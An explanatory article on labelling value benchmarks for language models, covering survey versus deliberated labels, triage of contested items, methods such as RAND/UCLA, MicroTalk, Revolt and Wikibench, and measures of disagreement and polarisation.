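# Reserving costly deliberation for contested items in value benchmarks

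## What is a value benchmark, and why deliberate over only some of its items?

A value benchmark is a set of questions or scenarios that researchers use to score a language model's moral and social judgments against people's. Each question or scenario is an item, and the full set of items that the benchmark represents is the item pool. Each item has a label, which is the human answer, or the spread of human answers, used as the standard. People now ask chatbots for moral advice, and a value benchmark is one way to measure how far that advice departs from what other people would say.

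A survey is the cheapest source of labels. In May 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 1,001 American adults whether each of 20 behaviours is morally acceptable or morally wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that supporters of all parties reject extramarital affairs, while the public is split almost evenly on doctor-assisted suicide. The Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets* gives the exact shares. Only 7% of respondents find affairs acceptable, while 49% find doctor-assisted suicide acceptable and 45% find it wrong. In a benchmark, affairs would be an easy item and doctor-assisted suicide a divisive one.

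Other benchmarks draw the same contrast with scenarios. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents 687 scenarios in which one of two actions is clearly preferable and 680 in which neither is. In one easy scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In a hard one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses all 1,367 scenarios to measure how similar two models' choices are.

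### How a model gets its score

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, offer a simple scoring rule for yes/no items. Their benchmark holds 1,618 everyday dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there are human answers to it and then calculate

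Δ = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that are "acceptable" |

A Δ of 0 is a perfect match. Suppose a model always answers "wrong" on affairs and "acceptable" on assisted suicide. Its Δ against the Gallup figures is 0.07 on affairs and 0.51 on assisted suicide. Under a cruder rule that gives a point for matching the most common human answer, this model would get full marks on both items.

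Russo and colleagues observed a similar contrast in ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models tracked human answers well where at least nine people in ten agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap between model and human answers grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models, often because a model gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

Items with more than two options need a measure of how far apart the options are. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a survey question about how high a priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. Among respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo scores models on such items by Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of the model's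 probability that would have to move to match the respondents' distribution, multiplied by the number of steps it would move along the scale. If neighbouring options are one step apart, a model that always picks "a top priority" is about 0.62 steps from the respondents, and one that always picks "should not be done" is about 2.38 steps away.

Scoring each item separately doesn't show how a person's values relate to one another. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements, and compared the structure of the rankings. They present this method as a complement to item-by-item benchmarks, which still need a label for every item.

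### Survey labels and deliberated labels

A survey label is the answer, or spread of answers, from people who respond alone. A deliberated label comes from people who first receive information about the item and discuss it in a group. The best-known procedure for collecting deliberated labels is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes it, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced briefing materials, hold structured discussions in small groups, let participants question experts who disagree with each other, and then poll them again on the same questions.

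Some researchers want the deliberated label because someone answering alone may lack a relevant fact or think for only a few seconds. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) studied annotators (people who label data for AI developers) who used a tool that prompted them to reflect on how their own position shaped their judgments. They worked more slowly, considered other perspectives and recognised limits to what they knew, which suggests that routine labelling is quicker and less reflective.

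Hewitt and colleagues add an argument from legitimacy. People who disagree about the right answer to a political question may still accept a fair process for reaching one, and participants in a deliberative poll who change their minds do so mostly for reasons they endorse. They also concede that someone has to choose the briefing materials, that no such choice is neutral, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. They built their benchmark to compare how chatbots shift users' opinions with how deliberation shifts them, so using deliberated answers to score a model's own judgments goes a step beyond their argument.

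### The cost, and the triage idea

A survey answer costs very little. KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, paid most respondents to a national poll $5 for a whole questionnaire, and others $10 or $15. Careful solo labelling is fairly quick. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators each spent about 26 hours on 500 items, or roughly three minutes an item, including the time to write a sentence explaining every label.

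Deliberation produces too few labels for a benchmark with a thousand items. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, draws on four of the largest American deliberative polls, with between 393 and 962 participants each, but has only 65 questions. It leaves out some topics the polls covered, such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since people deliberated, so labels of this kind also go out of date.

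*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested whether language models could stand in for the participants in a deliberation. It simulated America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters deliberated, by giving five models the voters' demographic profiles and balanced briefings. None of the models changed its answers as the people had. The voters became slightly less hostile to the opposing party (by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10), whereas GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile (by 0.50). Newer models may do better, but they would have to pass the same test before anyone could rely on them for labels.

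Triage is the other way to save money. The designers survey the whole item pool, then apply a flagging rule (a stated test) to select the items that divide people or seem to depend on facts. Only those go to deliberation. High-consensus items, on which survey answers agree beyond a stated threshold, keep their survey labels. Benchmark builders already divide labour in a similar way for quality control. In *D2VBench* (2026), two annotators check each draft dilemma. The team accepts their verdict when they agree, and experts on values decide when they differ. However, those checks cover whether a dilemma is clear and realistic, not how people ought to answer it.

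A triage design makes two assumptions:

- Agreement in the survey signals a label that deliberation would leave alone.
- Deliberation improves the labels of the items on which people divide.

If the assumption about agreement is false, nobody will normally notice, because nobody looks at the high-consensus items again. The assumption would fail, for instance, wherever most respondents share the same mistaken belief.

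The assumption about improvement is hard to test for a different reason. It has some support in crowdsourced labelling, the paid piecework that produces labels for many datasets. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites an earlier system, MicroTalk, which raised accuracy by having workers argue over contested items. But measuring accuracy requires a right answer to check against, and no such answer is available for a question about assisted suicide. For a value benchmark, "improves" has to mean something weaker, perhaps that the answers are better informed, or that the people who gave them would stand by them later.

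### Contested, fact-sensitive and mislabelled items

Divided answers can have quite different causes, and deliberation suits only some of them.

Doctor-assisted suicide is a contested item because people's answers split 49% to 45%, and careless error cannot explain a split that large. Many respondents on both sides presumably know what the practice involves and weigh it differently.

A fact-sensitive item is one on which answers would shift if respondents knew the relevant facts, whether or not they now disagree with one another. Foreign aid is an example. In KFF's poll of 1,322 American adults, 58% said the United States had been spending too much on it. On average, respondents thought aid took up 26% of the federal budget. After the interviewers told them the true figure was about 1%, the share saying "too much" dropped to 34%, falling by 31 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats.

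One sentence overturned the majority without any group discussion. Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* reports a similar result from a later poll of 2,022 voters, commissioned by the Rockefeller Foundation. Support for aid rose from 54% to 70% after voters heard the 1% figure. They also heard what the aid had accomplished, so part of that rise may come from a favourable briefing, which makes KFF's result the clearer evidence.

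An item can look contested only because some annotators mislabelled it. The clearest example comes from a task unrelated to values, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed four annotators a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and asked whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the statement implies this, one that it rules this out, and two that it does neither. At least a month later, all four reviewed the anonymized answers and explanations. The two outliers each rejected their own earlier answer, which ended the three-way split.

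In this study, a label counts as an error when everyone who gave it later rejects their own reasons for it. By that test, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. The items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the proportion in an ordinary dataset may well be lower. After the errors were removed, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so a good deal of the disagreement was real.

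The closest evidence on how much of the disagreement in a value benchmark comes from carelessness is from people comparing pairs of chatbot responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs in two large datasets. In samples of these disagreements, errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Differences of taste, such as how long a response should be, were far more common. Carelessness is still common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time.

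About a fifth of the splits that Zhang and colleagues examined arose because the prompt left the task unclear. Ambiguity means that each person is uncertain about an item, often because context is missing, whereas disagreement is a difference between people's answers that can persist even when everyone is sure. An ambiguous item may only need a rewrite, and a mislabelled one may only need a second look from the person who labelled it. Both remedies take much less effort than group deliberation.

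### When the spread is the label

Some researchers object to all of this because they think a benchmark should record the division. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace how views in their field have changed on human label variation, the term for legitimate differences between annotators as opposed to mistakes. Early researchers discarded it as noise, and later ones used it as a signal that could improve a model. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because a dataset that reduces many answers to one replaces the public's differing views with an artificial consensus.

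Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and similarly argue that labelling should map the range of human views instead of searching for a single right answer. They add that working conditions produce some of the agreement, since poorly paid annotators learn to give the answer they think the client wants.

On this view, the label for doctor-assisted suicide is simply "49% acceptable, 45% wrong", a model does well if its answers divide in the same proportions, and deliberation seems unnecessary. This is a strong objection to using group discussion to force a verdict. It is a weaker objection to deliberation in general, because a deliberated label can also be a distribution, and usually will be. On the America in One Room questions in *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation of participants' opinions, a measure of their spread, fell by only 0.13 points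 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants still disagreed afterwards, but they were better informed. That matters for questions like the one on foreign aid, where the 58% who said "too much" were largely expressing a mistake about the budget, which a faithful record of their answers would preserve.

Some uses of a benchmark require one answer per item. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions alongside it. Benchmark developers can similarly release all the individual answers and the majority answer computed from them.

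### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items. A first survey flags 200 of them as contested and finds high consensus on the other 800, and the budget allows for 200 deliberations. Deliberation would change the majority answer on 30% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Deliberation would then overturn 60 labels among the flagged items and 24 among the rest. A team that spends its whole budget on the flagged items finds all 60. If it instead picked 200 items at random, it would deliberate over about 40 flagged and 160 unflagged items and find about 17 changes (12 and 5). Triage finds far more changes for the same money, but it leaves 24 labels in the benchmark that deliberation would have reversed, and the team can't tell which they are.

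## How does a triage design work, step by step?

A full triage procedure has six steps:

1. Define the item pool and draw the benchmark's items from it.
2. Have a sample of people answer every item alone.
3. Apply the flagging rule to their answers.
4. Brief a group on the flagged items and let the group discuss them.
5. Have each member of the group answer those items again in private.
6. Keep both sets of answers and record which route produced each item's label.

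Three survey questions from the previous section illustrate these steps. Suppose the rule flags any item with at least a fifth of respondents on each side. The question on extramarital affairs, which only 7% of Gallup's respondents find acceptable, would keep its survey label. The question on doctor-assisted suicide, which split respondents 49% to 45%, would go to a group for deliberation. The question on foreign aid would too, since 58% of KFF's respondents said "too much".

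This rule catches the foreign aid item only by luck. If 90% had given that answer, the item would have passed as high-consensus. The simplest additional test for finding such items is to have someone read the whole list and mark every item that depends on a checkable fact.

People should answer privately both in the initial survey and after the discussion. If they can see each other's answers, as in a show of hands, they may follow them and make an item look more settled than it is. If the discussion group is made up of new people, they should also answer privately before anyone briefs them. Otherwise, a gap between the survey label and the deliberated label might exist only because different people answered.

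Benchmark designers can easily forget to record whether each label came from the survey or from deliberation. Users need this record to calculate a separate score for each set of labels, because a model can match one set and miss the other.

Researchers in medicine, paid crowdsourcing and Wikipedia moderation already use most of these steps. None of the four systems described below is a value benchmark or follows the whole procedure, so their results apply to value benchmarks only by analogy.

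### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

The oldest large-scale method similar to a triage design comes from medicine. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method around 1950. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted the method for medicine and added a face-to-face meeting. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure in detail.

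The researchers wanted to know which patients should have a given operation. Clinical trials rarely cover every combination of symptoms, medical history and test results that doctors see, so the method combines the available evidence with expert judgment. An operation counts as appropriate when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

The organisers first write the scenarios. For heart surgery, they write one for each combination of angina (chest pain) type, number of diseased arteries, strength of the heart's pumping, stress test result and surgical risk. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery, although Fitch and colleagues regard anything above 2,000 as hard to manage. Combining variables this way produces a well-defined item pool, but some combinations rarely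 occur in real patients. A value benchmark could use the same method, for instance by combining the size of a harm with who suffers it and whether that person agreed to the risk, and it would also produce some implausible scenarios.

Panels have 7 to 15 members, and nine is standard. Each member first reads a review of the medical literature, which takes five to ten hours. Members then rate every scenario at home from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). Practised panellists rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, so a list of 1,000 takes them about five to seven hours.

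In this scheme, a rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater can't judge the case. This is a serious flaw for a value benchmark because it mixes a firm view that an act is borderline with uncertainty. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding*, which applied the method to advice on informed consent in clinical studies, avoided the problem by adding a "don't know" option.

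The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member has a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's, without names. An experienced moderator works through the list chapter by chapter and spends the time on items whose ratings vary widely, because there is too little time to discuss them all. *Respiratory infections in children* reports on a panel of 12 health professionals who rated 1,134 scenarios about when parents should care for a sick child at home and when they should seek help, and then met for one day. An eight-hour day would have left about 25 seconds per scenario, including the time to rate it again.

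After each chapter, every panellist privately re-rates every scenario in it, including those that nobody discussed. The RAND/UCLA method differs from triage mainly in this step, because it concentrates discussion on disputed scenarios but collects new ratings on all of them. If an argument about one patient changes a panellist's mind about a similar patient on whom everyone had agreed, the new ratings will show it. Re-rating takes only ten minutes to half an hour per chapter.

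In a triage design, the answers people give on their own become the final labels for most items. Some panels instead use the first ratings only to start the discussion. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of cardiovascular preventive medication in older people*, panellists rated 450 scenarios at home, but the final judgments came entirely from the later meeting.

Descriptions of the method vary on this point. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, a newer manual by Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), the experts re-rate the scenarios they discussed, which is closer to triage.

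### The disagreement rule

For a nine-member panel, Fitch and colleagues define disagreement by counting the ratings at each end of the scale. A panel disagrees about a scenario if at least three members rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The label then depends on this test and on the median, which is the middle rating when all nine stand in order:

- "Appropriate" means a median of 7 to 9 without disagreement.
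- "Inappropriate" means a median of 1 to 3 without disagreement.
- "Uncertain" means a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.

Four invented panels show how the rule behaves.

| Nine ratings, in order | Median | Disagreement? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | No | Appropriate |
| 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Yes | Uncertain |
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | No | Uncertain |
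| 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | No | Appropriate |

The panel with ratings of 2, 2 and 3 against six high ones is split, while the panel whose ratings are all from 4 to 6 agrees that the case is borderline. Both get the label "uncertain". A doctor may reasonably be cautious in either situation, but a value benchmark has to keep the ratings themselves, because the label alone doesn't distinguish a moral controversy from a shared sense that an act is neither good nor bad.

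The last panel in the table shows another weakness. Its ratings span the whole scale, but only two fall between 1 and 3, so the panel doesn't count as disagreement under the rule. It doesn't count as agreement either, because the method's separate test for agreement allows at most two ratings outside the three-point band that contains the median, and this panel has four.

Counting also works awkwardly for other panel sizes. Panels of 11 to 13 members need four ratings at each end and panels of 14 to 16 need five, so adding a member can change the verdict even when the overall pattern of opinion stays the same. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore devised a measure that works for a panel of any size. They take the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, which leaves out the most extreme answers, and find disagreement when

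width of the range > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between the middle of the range and 5)

Fitch and colleagues give the example of a 12-member panel in which six members rated a scenario between 1 and 3, four rated it 6, and two rated it 7 or 8. The range is 3.7 wide, from 2.3 to 6.0. Its middle is 4.15, which is 0.85 away from 5, giving a threshold of about 3.63. The range is wider than the threshold, so the panel disagrees by this measure. Under the counting rule there is no disagreement, because only two members rated the scenario 7 or higher. If disagreement decided which items went to deliberation, this one would go under the first measure but not the second.

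### Real and artifactual disagreement

The moderator uses the meeting to find out why panellists disagree, often by asking whether they are thinking of different patients. Fitch and colleagues call a disagreement "real" when panellists hold different clinical views and "artifactual" when it comes from fatigue or misunderstanding. In one example, a heart surgery panel found that its list put patients with negative stress tests and patients with inconclusive ones in the same category. The panellists felt differently about the two groups, so they split the category and rated each part. A value benchmark can split an ambiguous item in the same way.

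A panellist whose rating stands apart from the rest may discover during the discussion that they circled the wrong number. Fitch and colleagues advise moderators against asking such a panellist why they differ from everyone else. An open question about how to treat the kind of patient under discussion brings out the reasoning without pressuring anyone to conform.

The moderator tells the panel at the outset that it need not reach consensus, and scenarios that still divide its members after the second rating are reported as "uncertain". Fitch and colleagues therefore reject the common description of the procedure as a "consensus method". Its purpose is to detect whether experts agree, and pressing them to agree would distort the measurement. The same applies to a value benchmark meant to measure whether considered opinion is divided.

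The labels may depend on who is on the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of panellists among the known weaknesses of Delphi methods, along with small samples that don't represent any larger population. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study in which three randomly selected panels agreed less about hysterectomy than three similar panels did about heart surgery, where the evidence was much stronger. Moral questions have no clinical trials behind them, so the designers of a value benchmark should expect two groups to differ on at least some items. They can measure how much by giving the same items to more than one group.

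The study of informed consent is the closest in subject to a value benchmark. Its 14 panellists, including five patient representatives and three ethics experts, first rated 53 recommendations individually. Based on these ratings, 34 recommendations counted as appropriate and 19 as uncertain. Under a triage design, the panel would have discussed only the uncertain ones at its meeting, or 36% of the list.

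### MicroTalk

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people a few cents per task, which is too little to fund a meeting of experts. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) replaced the meeting with written arguments that workers read at different times. The workers judged whether a sentence implies that a named person has lived in a named place. For example, a sentence that mentions President Bush's secretary of state implies that the secretary has lived in the United States, because the instructions let workers assume that someone who has held national office in a country has lived there.

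A worker first answers the question. If nobody has yet written an argument for that answer, the worker writes one. If an argument for the opposite answer already exists, the worker reads it and can then change or keep their answer. Workers therefore reconsider only when there is disagreement, but the first worker always has to write an argument, even if every later worker agrees.

Drapeau and colleagues explain that choice with an example in which five workers answer yes, yes, no, no, yes. If the system asks the first worker for an argument right away, three of the five read an opposing argument. If it waits for the first "no" before requesting any arguments, only one does. On an item where all five agree, asking early wastes one argument. That waste matters little when most items are hard, but in a value benchmark with 800 high-consensus items it would mean paying for 800 unneeded arguments,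 so waiting for disagreement makes more sense.

The researchers tested MicroTalk on 20 sentences chosen because earlier workers often got them wrong, and it reached 84% accuracy. Spending the same money on more independent answers gave 58% accuracy by majority vote and 64% with a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Votes after the first three or four workers hardly helped, because most people were making the same mistake.

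These gains are large, but the test was narrow. The correct answer for all 20 sentences was that the person had lived there, so the experiment can't show how well arguments help workers who wrongly think someone had lived in a place. The best result also depended on selecting workers. In an early version of the system, almost as many people gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. The researchers then kept only workers whose justifications scored as relatively complex on a readability formula. A value benchmark could hardly do the same, because its sample is supposed to represent the public and this step would exclude people who write more plainly and probably have less schooling.

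Two side experiments bear more directly on moral questions. In one, 51 workers only answered the questions, while 116 others also justified their answers and then read a counterargument. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71%. But the second group was already right 66% of the time before reading any counterargument, which suggests that writing down a reason accounted for much of the improvement. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that less able workers had dropped out of the longer task. If the effect is real, asking survey respondents for a sentence of explanation is an easy step to try before any group meets.

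In the other experiment, workers read counterarguments written either by fellow workers or by the researchers. They changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one of the researchers' better-written arguments. The share of changes that ended in the right answer was about the same in both cases. The researchers could tell this only because they had an answer key. Moral questions don't come with one, so a skilled advocate in the group could shift the label without anyone being able to tell whether it had improved.

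### Revolt

Sometimes workers disagree because the person who commissioned the labels hasn't decided what the categories mean. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that complete labelling guidelines are hard to write even for concepts that seem simple. Conscientious workers fill gaps in the guidelines in different ways, so screening out poor workers doesn't resolve this disagreement.

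Revolt uses disagreements between workers to find the gaps. Workers vote on each item. Where their votes differ, they explain their choices and sort the disputed items into groups by explanation. The person who needs the labels then decides how to label each group. In experiments, this produced good labels without written guidelines, though it cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they didn't. Someone who later wants to define the categories differently can relabel a group without collecting new answers.

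For a value benchmark, sorting disagreements by their cause is more useful than the final decision. Suppose respondents disagree about whether it is acceptable to read a partner's messages. If their explanations show that some imagined a partner suspected of cheating and others a partner suspected of planning self-harm, the item needs to be rewritten as two scenarios. If everyone imagined the same situation but weighed privacy differently, the disagreement is moral, and letting the benchmark's designers settle it would replace the public's values with their own.

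### Wikibench

Wikipedia's editors use AI tools to spot vandalism, but until recently they had no good way to check the tools against their own standards. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, a system that lets the editors create the test data themselves. It is the closest of the four to a value benchmark because it scores AI tools against a community's judgments about what counts as damage and bad faith.

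Every edit in the dataset can have several individual labels and one primary label. Only the person who gave an individual label can change it. The primary label is meant to express the community's shared view. By default, the first individual label becomes the primary label, which anyone may then change, as with a Wikipedia article. The system doesn't count votes, because under Wikipedia's rules polling is no substitute for discussion. When someone submits a label that differs from the primary one, they see a message encouraging them to discuss it on a page attached to the edit. On another page, people can sort the whole dataset by how much the labels differ.

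Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week in their normal work and labelled 757 edits. To check the results, the researchers took 33 edits whose primary label in Wikibench differed from the label a single editor had given under an older system. Five other editors, who hadn't seen either label, discussed these edits, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's labels. The test is small, but comparing deliberated labels with a separate group's conclusions is about the best check available when there is no answer key.

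The choice of labels also changed which AI tool scored higher. A newer tool had beaten an older one when its developers tested both on records of reverted edits. On the Wikibench data, the older tool won with a score of 0.84 against 0.79 (a perfect tool would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5). Editors revert edits for many reasons besides damage, and the newer tool was trained on those reverts. Value benchmarks face a similar risk if their labels are easy to collect but measure something slightly different from what the benchmark is meant to measure.

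Participants also recorded how confident they were. When labels conflict and many people report low confidence, the edit itself may be unclear, but if everyone is sure, they more likely disagree on principle. One disagreement of the second kind was over an edit that split a link in two. Some participants called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, and others replied that it made the text easier to read and that the guideline was optional.

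Wikibench has weaknesses that a value benchmark should avoid. Only 57% of the edits had labels from two or more people, so the rest could not show any disagreement. Anyone who labelled an edit through its own page could see all the earlier labels and who had given them, and one participant worried that less prominent editors would follow the "big guys". After one participant noticed that the dataset contained far too many damaging edits, the participants added a warning that it is not a representative sample of Wikipedia edits.

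### Choices a value benchmark has to make

The four systems answer the main design questions differently.

| System | What starts a discussion | Form of discussion | Output | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND/UCLA method | A moderator sees scattered ratings | Meeting of one or two days | "Appropriate", "uncertain" or "inappropriate" for every scenario | Panels agreed more where medical evidence was stronger |
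| MicroTalk | A worker's answer conflicts with an argument on file | One written counterargument | One answer per question | 84% accuracy, against 58% for a majority vote |
| Revolt | Workers' votes differ | Written explanations, then sorting | Groups of related items for the requester to label | Collaboration raised accuracy and lowered cost |
| Wikibench | A label differs from the primary label, or a participant raises an issue | Open discussion page | A primary label and all individual labels | Labels tended to match a separate group's consensus |

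In MicroTalk, a single dissenter triggers reconsideration, which works because each question gets only a handful of answers. Suppose carelessness alone makes one answer in 20 go against the rest. With five respondents, about 23% of clear items would have at least one dissenting answer, and with 30 respondents about 79% would. A benchmark that surveys many people per item therefore needs a higher threshold, or it will send most clear items to deliberation.

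The RAND/UCLA moderator uses judgment as well as statistics to decide what to discuss. This does little harm, since every scenario gets a new rating anyway. In a triage design, the same decision determines whether an item gets a survey label or a deliberated one, so the designers should write the rule down before they see the answers. A written rule also lets them state each item's inclusion probability (its chance of being selected for deliberation), which they need if they later want to correct the benchmark's score.

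There is still a good case for letting respondents flag items themselves. One Wikibench participant saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a picture of a coffee product from Southeast Asia, but a participant from Singapore had noted that the picture contained a company logo and so broke copyright. Most respondents would have missed this, and a rule based only on the spread of answers would not have flagged the edit. A survey box asking whether the answer depends on something other people may not know would take little effort to add and could pick up some fact-sensitive items. The designers would have to record these requests as a separate reason for selection, because respondents who care strongly about an issue could otherwise fill the agenda with it.

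The designers will sometimes have to reopen high-consensus items. In the Wikibench study, participants arguing over one edit, which added links to a passage already full of them, began to debate what "damaging" means and rewrote the definition for the whole dataset. If a group working on a value benchmark similarly decided that "acceptable" should mean "permissible" and not "admirable", the survey labels on all the other items would be based on the old definition, and the designers would have to repeat at least part of the survey. They can reduce the risk by running a few trial discussions before the main survey, when there are no survey labels to redo.

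Even with stable definitions, discussing one item can change people's views on another. The RAND/UCLA method detects this by having participants rate every scenario a second time. A triage design can detect some of these changes by asking the group to answer some high-consensus items again at the end of the meeting, without discussing them. This takes minutes, but it only shows how discussing other items affected people's answers. To find out how a full discussion of the high-consensus items would affect those answers, the designers need an audit sample, which is a random selection of unflagged items sent to deliberation.

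Online discussion may make such additions affordable. Khodyakov and colleagues describe ExpertLens, RAND's internet version of the method, in which panellists answer, discuss the results on a moderated message board over several days or weeks, and then answer again. The process usually takes less than four weeks and requires no travel. It also keeps participants at least partly anonymous, which should reduce the influence of prominent names that worried the Wikibench participant.

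Methods differ on whether discussion must end in agreement. MicroTalk always produces one answer, which suits a question with a right answer. The RAND/UCLA method lets a panel stay divided, and Wikibench collects a shared label while keeping each person's own. A value benchmark has good reason to combine the last two approaches by keeping the answers members give privately after discussion and calculating any single verdict from them. Having the group negotiate a verdict before those private answers are collected risks producing one that members don't agree with.

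## How is contestedness measured from a first round of survey answers?

An item's contestedness is easiest to measure as the share of survey respondents who gave the most common answer. Russo and colleagues describe each dilemma by this share, which runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for full agreement. A benchmark's designers could call an item high-consensus when at least 80% of respondents choose the same answer, and flag the rest as contested.

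This works acceptably for yes/no questions but less well for rating scales. For any question, the result depends on how many people answered, who they were and whether they were paying attention.

### Measures of disagreement

Let p stand for the share of respondents who chose a given option, and Σ for a sum over all the options. Three common measures are:

- majority share = the largest p
- entropy = −Σ p log₂ p
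- chance that two random respondents differ = 1 − Σ p²

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers divide evenly between two options. It can exceed 1 when there are more than two options. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how much 25 annotators disagreed about which of two chatbot responses was better.

The formula for two random respondents needs a correction in small samples, because nobody can be paired with themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected version as one step in calculating Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement across a whole dataset. If n people answer and n_k of them choose option k, the chance that two of them differ is

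1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / n(n − 1)

When five people split 4 to 1, the share of pairs that disagree is 0.40, while the formula without the small-sample correction gives 0.32. Kappa is a single number for all the items, so it can't be used to choose which ones to flag.

A rating scale also needs a measure of polarisation, meaning how far people gather in opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose the Opposition Index:

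2 × (the smaller of the low share and the high share) × (1 − the middle share)

On a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 2 are low and ratings of 4 and 5 are high. The index is 1 when half the respondents give low ratings and half give high ratings, and 0 when either group is empty. The table applies all four measures to invented items.

| Answers, in % | Majority share | Entropy | Chance two differ | Opposition Index |
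|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: 90, 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Yes/no: 70, 30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Yes/no: 50, 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three unordered options: 60, 20, 20 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.56 | – |
| Ratings 1 to 5, two camps: 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ratings 1 to 5, spread out: 6, 26, 36, 26, 6 | 0.36 | 2.03 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

All the measures rank yes/no items in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters for those items. With three options, their rankings can differ. The 60/20/20 item is less contested than an even yes/no split by majority share, but more contested by entropy.

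The two rating items at the bottom have the same average, 3, and the same variance, 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), so variance doesn't distinguish them. On one, half the respondents find an act somewhat wrong and half find it somewhat acceptable. On the other, most answers are near the midpoint, with fewer towards either end. The first three measures do worse than variance because they all score this spread-out item as more contested. They don't use the order of the options, so a 3 differs from a 4 as much as a 1 differs from a 5. Only the Opposition Index scores the item with two camps as more contested.

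Other polarisation measures also rank the two-camp item above the spread-out one, but by very different margins. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) uses normalized Distance From Unimodality (nDFU), which compares neighbouring bars of the histogram, moving outwards from the tallest. The score is the largest rise from one bar to the next, divided by the height of the tallest bar, or 0 if the bars never rise. The two-camp item scores 1 and the spread-out item scores 0.

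An older measure, van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement, is computed by cutting the histogram into flat layers and checking each one for gaps between occupied ratings. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) derives a 0-to-1 polarisation scale from it, on which the same two items score 0.42 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first item under nDFU and van der Eijk's measure, but both under the Opposition Index, where the second, spread-out item scores 0.41.

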